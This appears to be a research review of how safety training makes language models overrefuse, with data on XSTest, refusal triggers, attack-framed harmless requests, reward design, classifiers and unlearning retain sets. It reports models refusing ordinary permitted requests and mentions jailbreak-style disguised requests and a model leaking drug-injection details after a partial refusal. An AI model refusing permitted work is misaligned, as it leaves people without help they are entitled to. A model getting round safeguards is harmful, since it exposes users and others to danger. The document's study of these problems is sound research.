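### Pairs that differ only in what makes them harmful

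XSTest covers ten kinds of superficial resemblance between safe and unsafe prompts, including words with two meanings, figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets (gutting a fish), harmless settings (video games), and questions about historical events. Röttger and colleagues made the unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for instance by replacing "a Python process" with "a person" after "kill".

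Meta's Llama 2 refused all 200 unsafe prompts at least in part when used with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. But it also fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a harmless setting. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the safe prompts and partly refused 15.6%, so training was not the only cause of the overrefusal.

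Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the model reacts to certain words instead of the whole request. If "kill" appeared in the safety training data mostly in harmful requests, the word alone would have become a good predictor of refusal. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data. They suggest contrastive examples as one remedy.

A version of the two-weight model shows why such examples could work. Suppose the output is a refusal score and the two features represent suspicious wording and harmful intent. A harmful request has features (1, 1), its harmless twin has (1, 0), and an ordinary request has (0, 0). Raising the harmful request's score by 1 with the smallest possible update changes the weights by (0.5, 0.5), which also raises the twin's score by 0.5. Retaining the ordinary request doesn't change this update, because that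 request's score doesn't depend on either weight. Retaining the twin keeps the first weight fixed, so the update becomes (0, 1), which still raises the harmful request's score by 1 but leaves the twin's score unchanged.

This depends on the model representing harmful intent clearly. If the harmful request's features were (1, 0.2), the second weight would have to change by 5 to avoid refusing the harmless twin, and the model would need much more training to learn to tell the two apart.

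### Refusal triggers

The misleading feature can also be an ordinary word or phrase. Xue and colleagues define refusal triggers as the harmless cues that remain in a harmful training request after removing whatever makes it harmful. One of their harmful requests is for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. The corresponding trigger is a request for instructions on opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. Filing cabinets, offices and the phrase "explain the steps" are harmless, but they appear in requests that the model is trained to refuse.

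To extract a trigger, they had the language model GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful request and rewrite the request to include only those. They then checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewritten request. They also produced three levels of paraphrase. The first changes only the wording, the second may drop one element, and the third may drop several. At the third level, the filing-cabinet request becomes a general question about obtaining documents safely in an office.

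The next table shows refusal rates on these harmless requests for a version of Llama 3 previously retrained to refuse less. As before, α is the weight on the loss for harmful requests.

| Harmless requests | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless data (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| First paraphrase | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Second paraphrase | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
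| Third paraphrase | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

After training on refusals only, the model refused almost everything, so we can learn little from that column about triggers in particular. In the last column, which is more informative, the refusal rate fell by 26 percentage points from the original triggers to the most distant paraphrases, but the model still refused even these nearly half the time. Llama 2 showed the same pattern after a related kind of refusal training, with its refusal rate falling from 66.94% to 31.73%.

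Xue and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states for ordinary requests and for the triggers. The requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the closeness caused the refusals.

Shared cues can't explain all overrefusal. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B on refusals of about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and propaganda. The model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%, although most of them have nothing to do with politics. Without harmless examples, the model apparently learned to refuse in general as well as to refuse political manipulation.

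### Matched examples against general ones

If harmless cues cause refusals, the obvious remedy is to put examples containing those cues in the retain set, with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, using the same version of Llama 3. The first four rows of the table give refusal rates for harmless requests, and the last gives the rate of compliance with harmful ones. Lower is better in every row.

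| Test | Before training | Alpaca | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (ordinary requests) | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.00% | 96.00% | 56.00% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| SorryBench (harmful requests) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples led to far less overrefusal with about a ninetieth of the data, but to slightly more harmful compliance. The table shows higher refusal after training on every harmless test, although Xue and colleagues write that their method reduced refusal below its level before training. Across all their models and training methods, including one that used rewards, refusal fell below the starting level in only two of twenty comparisons.

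They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is unreliable. When Röttger and colleagues checked a similar method against human judgement, it found refusals in 48.4% of Llama 2's replies to safe prompts, whereas people found full or partial refusals in 59.6%. For GPT-4, the method found 13.2% and people found 8.4%. The method counted one of GPT-4's answers as a refusal because it began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. Errors of this size could explain the smaller difference on SorryBench, but not the difference on Koala.

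The result for school mathematics casts more doubt on the comparison. The model refused 96% of these problems after training on 22,000 general instructions, which is unusual. Bianchi and colleagues used nearly as many instructions from the same collection, and their models kept answering general requests. Something else in Xue and colleagues' training, such as how often the model saw each kind of example, may have made Alpaca look worse than it usually is. They also didn't test 248 random Alpaca examples, which would have shown whether the size of the set mattered.

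Another of their experiments gives a fairer test, because all its harmless examples came from the triggers. They replaced the matched examples with the second or third level of paraphrase:

| Harmless training examples | Refusal on Koala | Compliance on SorryBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original triggers | 21.11% | 7.95% |
| Second paraphrase | 54.56% | 3.46% |
| Third paraphrase | 60.34% | 4.23% |

The paraphrases prevented refusals on Koala about as poorly as Alpaca did, so close resemblance seems to matter more than the number of examples. The first drop is surprisingly large, since the second paraphrase may omit only one element of a request. Repeated runs would help show whether such a small change has this effect.

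López-Ávila and colleagues tested matched examples by having a language model turn each political training request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. Adding 4,986 of the harmless requests to training, with a KL retain loss, lowered refusal of the harmless requests in 1,539 new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusal of the harmful requests fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The experiment did not include a random set of harmless political requests of the same size for comparison, so part of the improvement may come from having more harmless data on politics rather than from the matching.

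They also built a set of 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, covering 18 categories. Adding these to the refusal examples reduced refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, which the political pairs match less naturally. The main text and a chart's caption are inconsistent about whether this addition made harmful responses more or less common.

### Harmless requests framed like attacks

People who want to get around a model's safeguards often disguise a harmful request, and developers train models to refuse such requests too. This creates another misleading cue, because a harmless request can share the unusual framing. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set with both kinds of harmless example:

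| Part | Number of prompts | Response in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Plain harmless requests, many with suspicious words or sensitive topics | 50,050 | Helpful answer |
| Harmful requests framed like attacks | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Harmless requests framed like attacks | 78,706 | Helpful answer |

The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and 50,000 examples from each part, then repeated the training without some of the parts. The next table shows how often each model complied with new harmful attack-like requests, refused new harmless attack-like requests, and refused XSTest's safe prompts.

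| WildJailbreak parts in training | Attack-like harmful, complied | Attack-like harmless, refused | XSTest safe, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful parts | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain harmful | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Plain harmful and plain harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Attack-like harmful | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Attack-like harmful and attack-like harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

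Overrefusal depended on how the harmful training examples were framed. Training on plain harmful requests hardly affected refusal of attack-like harmless ones, but training on attack-like harmful requests made the model refuse 54.8% of them. The 300,000 general instructions in every mixture didn't prevent this. Adding attack-like harmless requests reduced that rate to 2.8%. A developer who adds a new style of harmful request therefore also needs harmless requests in that style. XSTest would not have shown the problem, because refusal of its safe prompts changed by only a few percentage points in any of these runs.

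The same automatic procedure generated the attack-like test requests and the training data. The refusal rate may be low partly because the model was trained on requests in that style, and it could be higher on requests written by people.

### Choosing harmful examples by difficulty

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, chose harmful training examples based on the model's own mistakes. Before training the model, they sampled 64 of its responses to each of 5,000 attack-like harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts that sometimes but not always led to harmful responses, which left 2,388 for Llama 3 8B and 2,488 for Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained on the half with the highest share of harmful responses, using one of the model's own safe responses as the answer to each prompt.

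The harmless examples were drawn at random from WildJailbreak's harmless requests that look like attacks. Four responses were sampled for each request, and the request was kept if the model answered it at least once. The answer became the training response. Training alternated between one harmful example and one harmless example.

The comparison included a random half of the eligible harmful prompts. The table first shows compliance with harmful requests in WildJailbreak's test set, then refusal of the set's harmless requests that resemble attacks.

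| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 11.5% / 22.4% | 20.1% / 14.3% |
| Hardest half | None | 2.1% / 83.8% | 1.1% / 90.0% |
| Random half | None | 3.1% / 78.6% | 0.9% / 91.4% |
| Hardest half | Equal number | 5.1% / 49.0% | 3.4% / 66.2% |
| Random half | Equal number | 7.9% / 30.0% | 6.8% / 52.4% |

Adding harmless examples lowered refusal of harmless requests by 24 to 49 points and raised compliance with harmful ones by 2 to 6 points. As a control for the general effect of further training, each model was also trained on its own answers to plain harmless prompts. This raised refusal of attack-like harmless requests by only 10 points on the larger model and 3 on the smaller one, so training on refusals of harmful requests caused most of the overrefusal.

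When harmless examples were included, training on the hardest half of the harmful prompts led to less harmful compliance than training on a random half, but 14 to 19 points more overrefusal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which also contains easier harmful prompts, teaches a finer distinction. So the choice of harmful examples affects overrefusal even when the harmless ones stay the same.

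Both mixtures used the same random draw of harmless examples, so the experiment doesn't test how to select them. The filter on that draw even works against adversarial selection, because it discards any request that the model refused all four times. For the larger model, this removed about 9% of the requests, the ones where overrefusal was worst. A developer could keep these requests by taking answers from another model or from people.

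Even the best mixture left refusal above its starting level, whereas *WildTeaming at Scale* reported almost no refusal. The gap could be because that experiment used about 50,000 attack-like harmless requests, compared with roughly 1,200 here, or because it started from a base model instead of one that already refused many such requests.

### The responses matter as well

López-Ávila and colleagues reduced overrefusal by changing the answers in their retain set. They started with about 5,000 general prompts with answers from an outside collection, then replaced the answers with Qwen3's own, after a classifier had checked that these were not refusals. Refusal of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version of their training and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, while harmful responses became slightly more common. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the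 new source of answers, the checking, or both.

One possible reason is that the KL retain loss keeps the model's predictions fixed only on the text in the retain data. If another model wrote that text, the loss may do little to preserve how the trained model would normally begin an answer.

The wording of the responses to harmful requests also affects overrefusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on rationales, and on both. Models trained on rationales alone refused the fewest harmless requests, whether they had 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. A developer can therefore reduce overrefusal without changing the retain set. One possible explanation is that a stock refusal fits any prompt, so training can make it more likely for harmless prompts too, while a rationale has to refer to something in the request.

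### Is there a right proportion?

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested mixtures of 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples meant to prevent overrefusal, and found the best balance with 1,200 of each. Equal numbers are a reasonable starting point, but the model Gupta and colleagues trained on a one-to-one mixture still refused 30% to 66% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

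Other results make a universal ratio look unlikely. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, a model trained on a mixture with about 9% harmful requests showed exaggerated caution on more than half of XSTest's safe prompts. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, harmful requests made up about a quarter of the mixture in the run with both harmful parts, yet the model refused only 10% of the same safe prompts. The comparison is rough because the models, responses and ways of counting refusals all differed, but the share of harmful data clearly doesn't determine overrefusal by itself.

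Adding safety examples can make a model less safe if their quality is poor. *DataRx* (2026) tested mixing safety examples into training on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more of XSTest's safe prompts. But increasing the share of examples from the BeaverTails collection made the model less safe, possibly because many of them were noisy. A few examples from the Aegis collection improved safety considerably, but adding more sometimes made it worse again. A developer who changes only the proportions of the mix may therefore get more overrefusal without any gain in safety.

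### Contrastive refinement and unseen requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the spread of refusal before refusal training begins. Its explanation for the spread is that gradients overlap, as in unlearning, so a step that teaches the model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others with similar gradients.

They measured a version of this overlap for the first token of the reply, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between the harmful prompts and the similar harmless ones was high from the start and stayed high during refusal training. Their measure gives the size of the overlap but not its sign, so it doesn't show in which direction training on one prompt affects the other. They also tracked the probability of refusal directly in one small model, and it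 rose to about 10% even for an ordinary question about hurricanes.

Their method, contrastive refinement, has two stages:

1. **Separate the prompts.** Take 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another collection. At a middle layer, train the hidden states of prompts from the same group to be similar and those of prompts from different groups to be dissimilar, with most pressure on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. Leave the later layers unchanged.
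2. **Train refusals as usual.** Use 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 different harmful prompts with safe responses.

In the two-weight model, the first stage corresponds to strengthening the feature for harmful intent, so the second stage can change the weights less. After the first stage, the measured overlap between harmful prompts and similar harmless ones was much lower.

Lu and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and with a version that added the same XSTest prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. They tested three models on XSTest and on four other sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, including OR-Bench. The table gives refusal rates. The last three columns are averages over the four sets that the models had not trained on.

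| Model | XSTest, ordinary | XSTest, prompts added | XSTest, refinement | Unseen, ordinary | Unseen, prompts added | Unseen, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27% | 25% | 2% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 26% | 7% | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 16% | 7% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% |

Adding the XSTest prompts as ordinary training data did not change average refusal on the unseen sets for two of the three models. Refusal on XSTest itself fell by only 2 to 8 points, even though the models had just trained on those prompts. The 250 prompts made up little more than 1% of the mixture, so adding more of them or weighting them more heavily might have reduced refusal more. Using the same prompts for contrastive refinement reduced refusal on the unseen sets by about half or more.

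The share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 72% to 81% on the smallest model and fell by only a point or two on the others. But on Llama 3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%, and a language model judge preferred its general answers to those of the ordinarily trained model only 46% of the time. Little in the first stage preserves the model's knowledge, apart from a prediction loss with a very small weight.

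The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of harmless prompts contributed. A version that separated harmful prompts from randomly chosen ordinary ones would have tested whether the harmless prompts needed to resemble harmful ones, as XSTest's were written to do.

Transfer also looks weaker when the harmless requests are framed like attacks. Gupta and colleagues tested their mixtures on such requests from a second collection, WildGuardMix. The larger model refused 40% to 51% of them and the smaller one 54% to 73%, compared with about 20% before training. Both models refused more of these requests than of the requests from WildJailbreak, the source of the harmless training examples. A developer who tests only on requests from the same source as the retain set would therefore underestimate how often the model refuses other harmless requests.

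## What plays the part of the retain set in harmlessness tuning?

In refusal training, someone supplies a written answer for each harmless request. When a developer trains with rewards instead, the model writes its own responses and a score determines which kinds become more likely, so there is no fixed answer to preserve. Developers who work this way seldom mention a retain set, but parts of their training do the same job. A typical objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

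*q* × average reward on harmful prompts
+ (1 − *q*) × average reward on harmless prompts
− λ × average KL divergence from the starting model on all prompts

where *q* is the share of harmful prompts. The second term covers harmless prompts only, including any borderline ones. The third resembles the KL retain loss in unlearning, but it also covers the harmful prompts, where it resists the change that the developer wants. None of the terms covers a prompt that never comes up in training.

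The reward usually comes from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. Harmless data is therefore used twice, first as comparisons for training the preference model and then as prompts for training the language model. A mistake at either stage can cause overrefusal.

### Helpfulness comparisons and the KL penalty

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave an early account of this balance in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid workers to talk to language models and collected two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, the workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000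 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness, so helpfulness made up nearly three-quarters of the total.

They trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and using helpfulness comparisons for the rest. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal tends to be the better response to a harmful request and the worse one to a harmless request. Larger models were less sensitive to the mix. When the weight on the harmlessness comparisons rose from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

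Training the preference model on both kinds of data did not by itself prevent overcaution. Many of the early language models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that replies such as "I can't answer that" are easy to learn and score well on harmful prompts, while helpfulness is harder to learn. Training had therefore gone too far on harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve. Raising the share of helpfulness prompts in the second stage partly solved the problem.

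They also blamed their harmlessness data. The workers had picked the more harmful response, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave little idea of a very good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains why the request is harmful.

The KL penalty can't have protected much in these experiments. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and write that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Suppose the starting model gives a particular refusal to a harmless prompt 1% of the time, and training makes it give that refusal every time. The KL divergence on that prompt is log(1/0.01), or 4.6, so the penalty is only 0.0046. By the paper's formula for converting scores into choices, people would prefer a response that scores 0.0046 higher 50.1% of the time. Even a tiny scoring error in favour of refusing would outweigh this penalty, so the protection had to come from the harmless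 prompts and their rewards.

Some skills survived without any such prompts. Bai and colleagues applied the same training to models that had already learned to program in Python, using feedback data that contained hardly any code. The largest model then solved slightly more programming problems than before, while smaller models solved fewer. As with the mix of comparisons, different kinds of behaviour seem to interfere less with each other in larger models.

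### Rewarding answers to borderline prompts

Ordinary helpfulness data mainly keeps the model from refusing ordinary requests. *Llama 2* (2023) measured how often Meta's model refused harmless prompts as its developers added more safety data. The refusal rate rose on both test sets, one of ordinary prompts and one of borderline prompts. With all the safety data, it was still only about 0.05% on the ordinary prompts but much higher on the borderline ones.

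For Llama 3, Meta added borderline prompts to the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes them as closely related to the harmful prompts but paired with helpful answers, like the contrastive examples in refusal training. Meta then tried different ratios of harmful, borderline and general examples. The model with 8 billion weights needed a higher proportion of safety data than the one with 70 billion to be about equally safe, so the right ratio varies even within one family of models.

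The same idea works with rewards. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained on 2,679 prompts that the model should answer, 2,679 that it should refuse briefly, and 513 about self-harm that called for a more sympathetic refusal. The prompts to answer included ordinary requests and borderline ones, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising the history of a crime. The reward for a response was

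total reward = helpfulness score + Σ *w*ᵢ × φᵢ

where the helpfulness score comes from a preference model trained on helpfulness alone. Most of the φᵢ are probabilities, estimated by another language model, that some statement about the response is true, for example that it refuses or that it criticises the user. The developers fitted the weights *w*ᵢ so that the total reward would rank prepared responses in the right order. On a prompt that the model should answer, an answer has to rank above a refusal. Whenever the model refuses such a prompt during training, it therefore loses reward, whether or not anyone foresaw that particular refusal.

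The table compares this method with training on helpfulness data alone and with adding comparisons made by experienced human labellers. For the first two columns, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
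| Human safety comparisons added | 0% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Training with the rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses and added about one point of overrefusal, while training with the human comparisons removed all the unsafe responses but added more than 13 points. Up to 198 of the 283 harmless prompts in the human test came from XSTest, and the model trained with human comparisons refused few of those. Most of its refusals were probably on the other prompts, which were real user messages that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe. These seem to have been a harder test of overrefusal than XSTest.

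Mu and colleagues also varied the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and overrefusal. The quality of the language model used as judge mattered too, especially on prompts to answer. With the smallest judge, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons on prompts to answer, but in only 5.2% on prompts to refuse. With the largest, the error rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. Overrefusal fell as the judge got larger.

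In preference training, a harmless prompt protects against overrefusal only if the preference model learns that refusing it is wrong. The model trained with human comparisons at first refused every harmless prompt in the test. Its training data contained plenty of harmless prompts, but only about a third of them came with a refusal among the low-ranked responses. Refusals therefore appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the preference model scored a refusal of a harmless prompt almost as highly as a helpful answer. These safety comparisons made up 1% of the preference model's data. The developers fixed the problem by replacing one weaker response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

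### When the target is a safe partial answer

All of these methods treat each prompt as calling for either an answer or a refusal. Some prompts fit neither category, because a general answer would be harmless but a detailed one could help someone do damage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained with refusals. It fully answered a technical question about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same question. Adding the first wording to a retain set as the harmless counterpart of the second would make things worse, since both ask for the same risky details.

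OpenAI's alternative, introduced with GPT-5, judges the response instead of the request. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the risky details, or decline and suggest something else. In the reward stage, its score is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives. The following values are invented to show how the incentives work.

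| Response | Reward on a harmless prompt | Reward on a risky prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A bare refusal earns little on any prompt, so training now discourages it even on risky prompts. The harmless examples therefore have to teach the model when to go beyond a cautious partial answer, rather than when to answer at all, as they do in refusal training. If there are too few of them, the model is more likely to give vague answers to harmless questions than to refuse them outright. The product also lets the model trade some safety for helpfulness. If a full answer to a borderline prompt got a safety score of 0.7, it would earn more than the safe partial answer.

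Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with refusal training, using two models that differed only in their safety training and about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method gave safer responses when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe ones otherwise. Its safe responses were also more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4, by more than a point on malicious prompts and by small but significant amounts on harmless and unclear ones. Human reviewers, who saw 2,000 of the prompts, rated 90% of the new method's responses safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found its response more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

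The paper measures overrefusal only indirectly. A bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, so refusing harmless prompts lowers the average, but many slightly vague answers could lower it just as much as a few refusals. The clearest gain was on malicious prompts, where the baseline often gave a bare refusal and almost any constructive reply would score higher.

The target matters in supervised training too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama 3.1 8B trained with 1,024 safety examples answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts when the targets were rationales, but only 24% when they were bare refusal statements. It complied with at most 3% of harmful requests either way. A method can also change the target and still distinguish prompts to answer from prompts to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps that distinction and tries only to make the responses to harmful requests more explanatory and constructive.

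### Harmless data for separate classifiers

Some developers also use a classifier, a separate model that checks requests and responses and blocks the harmful ones. Training it can't damage the main model's knowledge, because the two don't share weights. But when it blocks a harmless request, the effect on the user is the same as a refusal, so the classifier needs harmless training examples of its own.

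In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generates many of its harmless training examples from a "constitution", a written list of categories of harmful and harmless content. To test the effect of the harmless categories, Anthropic trained classifiers without the examples generated from them, but kept a fixed pool of other harmless text. Including the generated examples improved robustness against attacks by more than 40%.

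Harmless data makes a classifier better at stopping attacks because, according to the paper, it helps separate harmless requests from harmful ones when the developers set the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request. If many harmless requests get high scores, the threshold has to be high to let them through, and more attacks get through too. Once the classifier gives those harmless requests low scores, the developers can lower the threshold without blocking more harmless traffic.

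In preliminary experiments, the developers also looked for harmless categories that one version of the classifier blocked too often, added them to the constitution and retrained the classifier, which then blocked fewer harmless requests. Like adversarial selection, this procedure directs new harmless examples to where the damage is greatest, but it selects whole categories between training runs instead of single examples during a run.

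### What developers report in 2026

Developers now publish overrefusal rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The tests used both harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused and the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely. "Alone" means access through the API without a system prompt, and "chat" means the claude.ai website, which adds one.

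| Model | Harmless refused, alone | Harmless refused, chat | Unsafe responses, alone | Unsafe responses, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

These rates are far below those in most overrefusal research, although the tests differ. On its own, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests but also gave the most unsafe responses. Many of the unsafe responses concerned illegal drugs, where the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case it wouldn't name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. A partial answer like this can fail in a way that a bare refusal can't. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. The website's system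 prompt prevented most of the unsafe responses and raised overrefusal by about a third of a percentage point.

The table covers tests that Anthropic ran on the model and its system prompt, without the classifiers. The cybersecurity classifiers block more harmless work. According to the system card, they raise fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than they did for Fable 5 at launch, but still trigger more often than those for Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), notes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Since the two models share their weights, the safeguards must account for the gap. A user who sees only the 0% in the table would not expect this gap, though it isn't a refusal rate.

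A test closer to hazardous material can also give very different refusal rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) had Claude models screen biological sequences for danger. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, compared with 0.59% of harmless requests in Anthropic's own test. Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Haiku 4.5 refused none, but it didn't refuse any of the toxins either. These refusals could have come from the models or from classifiers in front of them, so it's unclear which would need more harmless training data.

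In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, meaning that neither got worse and at least one got better. Anthropic also has newer figures, in the system card it released with Fable and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that system card.

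Anthropic's September card describes the training data only in general terms. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then mentions further training towards the values in Claude's constitution, a statement of how the model should behave. It doesn't state how many harmless examples the model saw, how closely they resembled harmful ones, or how the developers chose them. The papers by Bai, Mu and their colleagues give more of this detail, but for much older models.

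## How can the retain set let the removed behaviour survive or return?

The retain set, the harmless data used to protect a model's other behaviour, can also let the removed behaviour survive or return. Its examples can contain or imply the removed fact, or resemble the forget set so closely that protecting them blocks the forgetting. If they differ from the forget set in some obvious way, such as a single word, the model can learn to react to that word and keep the knowledge. Further training on the retain set can also revive knowledge that seemed to be gone. A weak forgetting method can produce the same symptoms with any retain set, so only a controlled comparison can show whether the method or the retain set is responsible.

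### Retained facts that imply the removed one

Searching the retain set for the same names and similar sentences will find many examples that reword the removed fact. Facts that imply it only when combined are harder to find.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines this problem for facts of the form (subject, relation, object). Let *K* be the facts that the model knew at first, *U* the facts that it lost in unlearning, and *R* a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

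*k* does not follow from *K* \ *U* by the rules in *R*

where *K* \ *U* means the facts that remain. If the model has lost *k* but still knows facts that imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

Take an invented couple from that paper, Camila Flores and Xavier Ross, and suppose that they have a daughter, Lena. The model should forget that Lena is Camila's child, and the retain set contains two other facts:

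- (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
- (Xavier Ross, child, Lena Ross)

Neither fact mentions Camila and Lena together, but the two imply the removed fact when combined with the rule that a child of someone's husband is also that person's child. The rule fails for stepchildren, but it is right often enough for the model to infer the removed fact. Dropping one of the two facts from the retain set doesn't prevent this if the model still remembers it. The developer has to move one of them to the forget set and can choose the less important one. Moving both would remove more than necessary.

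Xiong, Pepe and Chang, in *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, measure overlap automatically by having a language model turn both sets into facts of this form. For each retain fact, they then compute the share of its people and things that also occur in the forget facts. Both retained facts above would score 0.5, because each contains either Camila or Lena, but so would the harmless fact that Camila works at a bakery. The score is useful for finding examples that need checking, but not for identifying which of them imply the removed fact.

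Their results also suggest that shared names alone do little to preserve removed knowledge. They split MUSE's retain sets into low-overlap and high-overlap parts and trained with each, using gradient ascent and a KL retain loss. On news articles, forget-set performance fell by 50% with the low-overlap part and 56% with the high-overlap part. On the Harry Potter books, it fell by 82% with either. Forgetting should have been weaker with high overlap if shared names made the retain loss reteach the removed facts.

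*GONE* (2026) prevents some overlap by choosing retain facts that involve a different relation from the forget fact. In the example, this would exclude Xavier's child. But it would also exclude Nelson Mandela's date of birth when the model must forget J. K. Rowling's, and questions like that were the most useful neighbours in Chang and Lee's experiments. A more precise filter would apply the deduction rules to the retained facts and reject only combinations that imply the target. Peleg and colleagues warn that forget facts can also end up in the retain set when a language model builds the network of facts used to separate the two sets.

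Neither a filter nor a person can label some examples until the developer decides what the model may say about them. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, ask whether a model that has unlearned biological weapons should still answer a question about Botox as a treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon.

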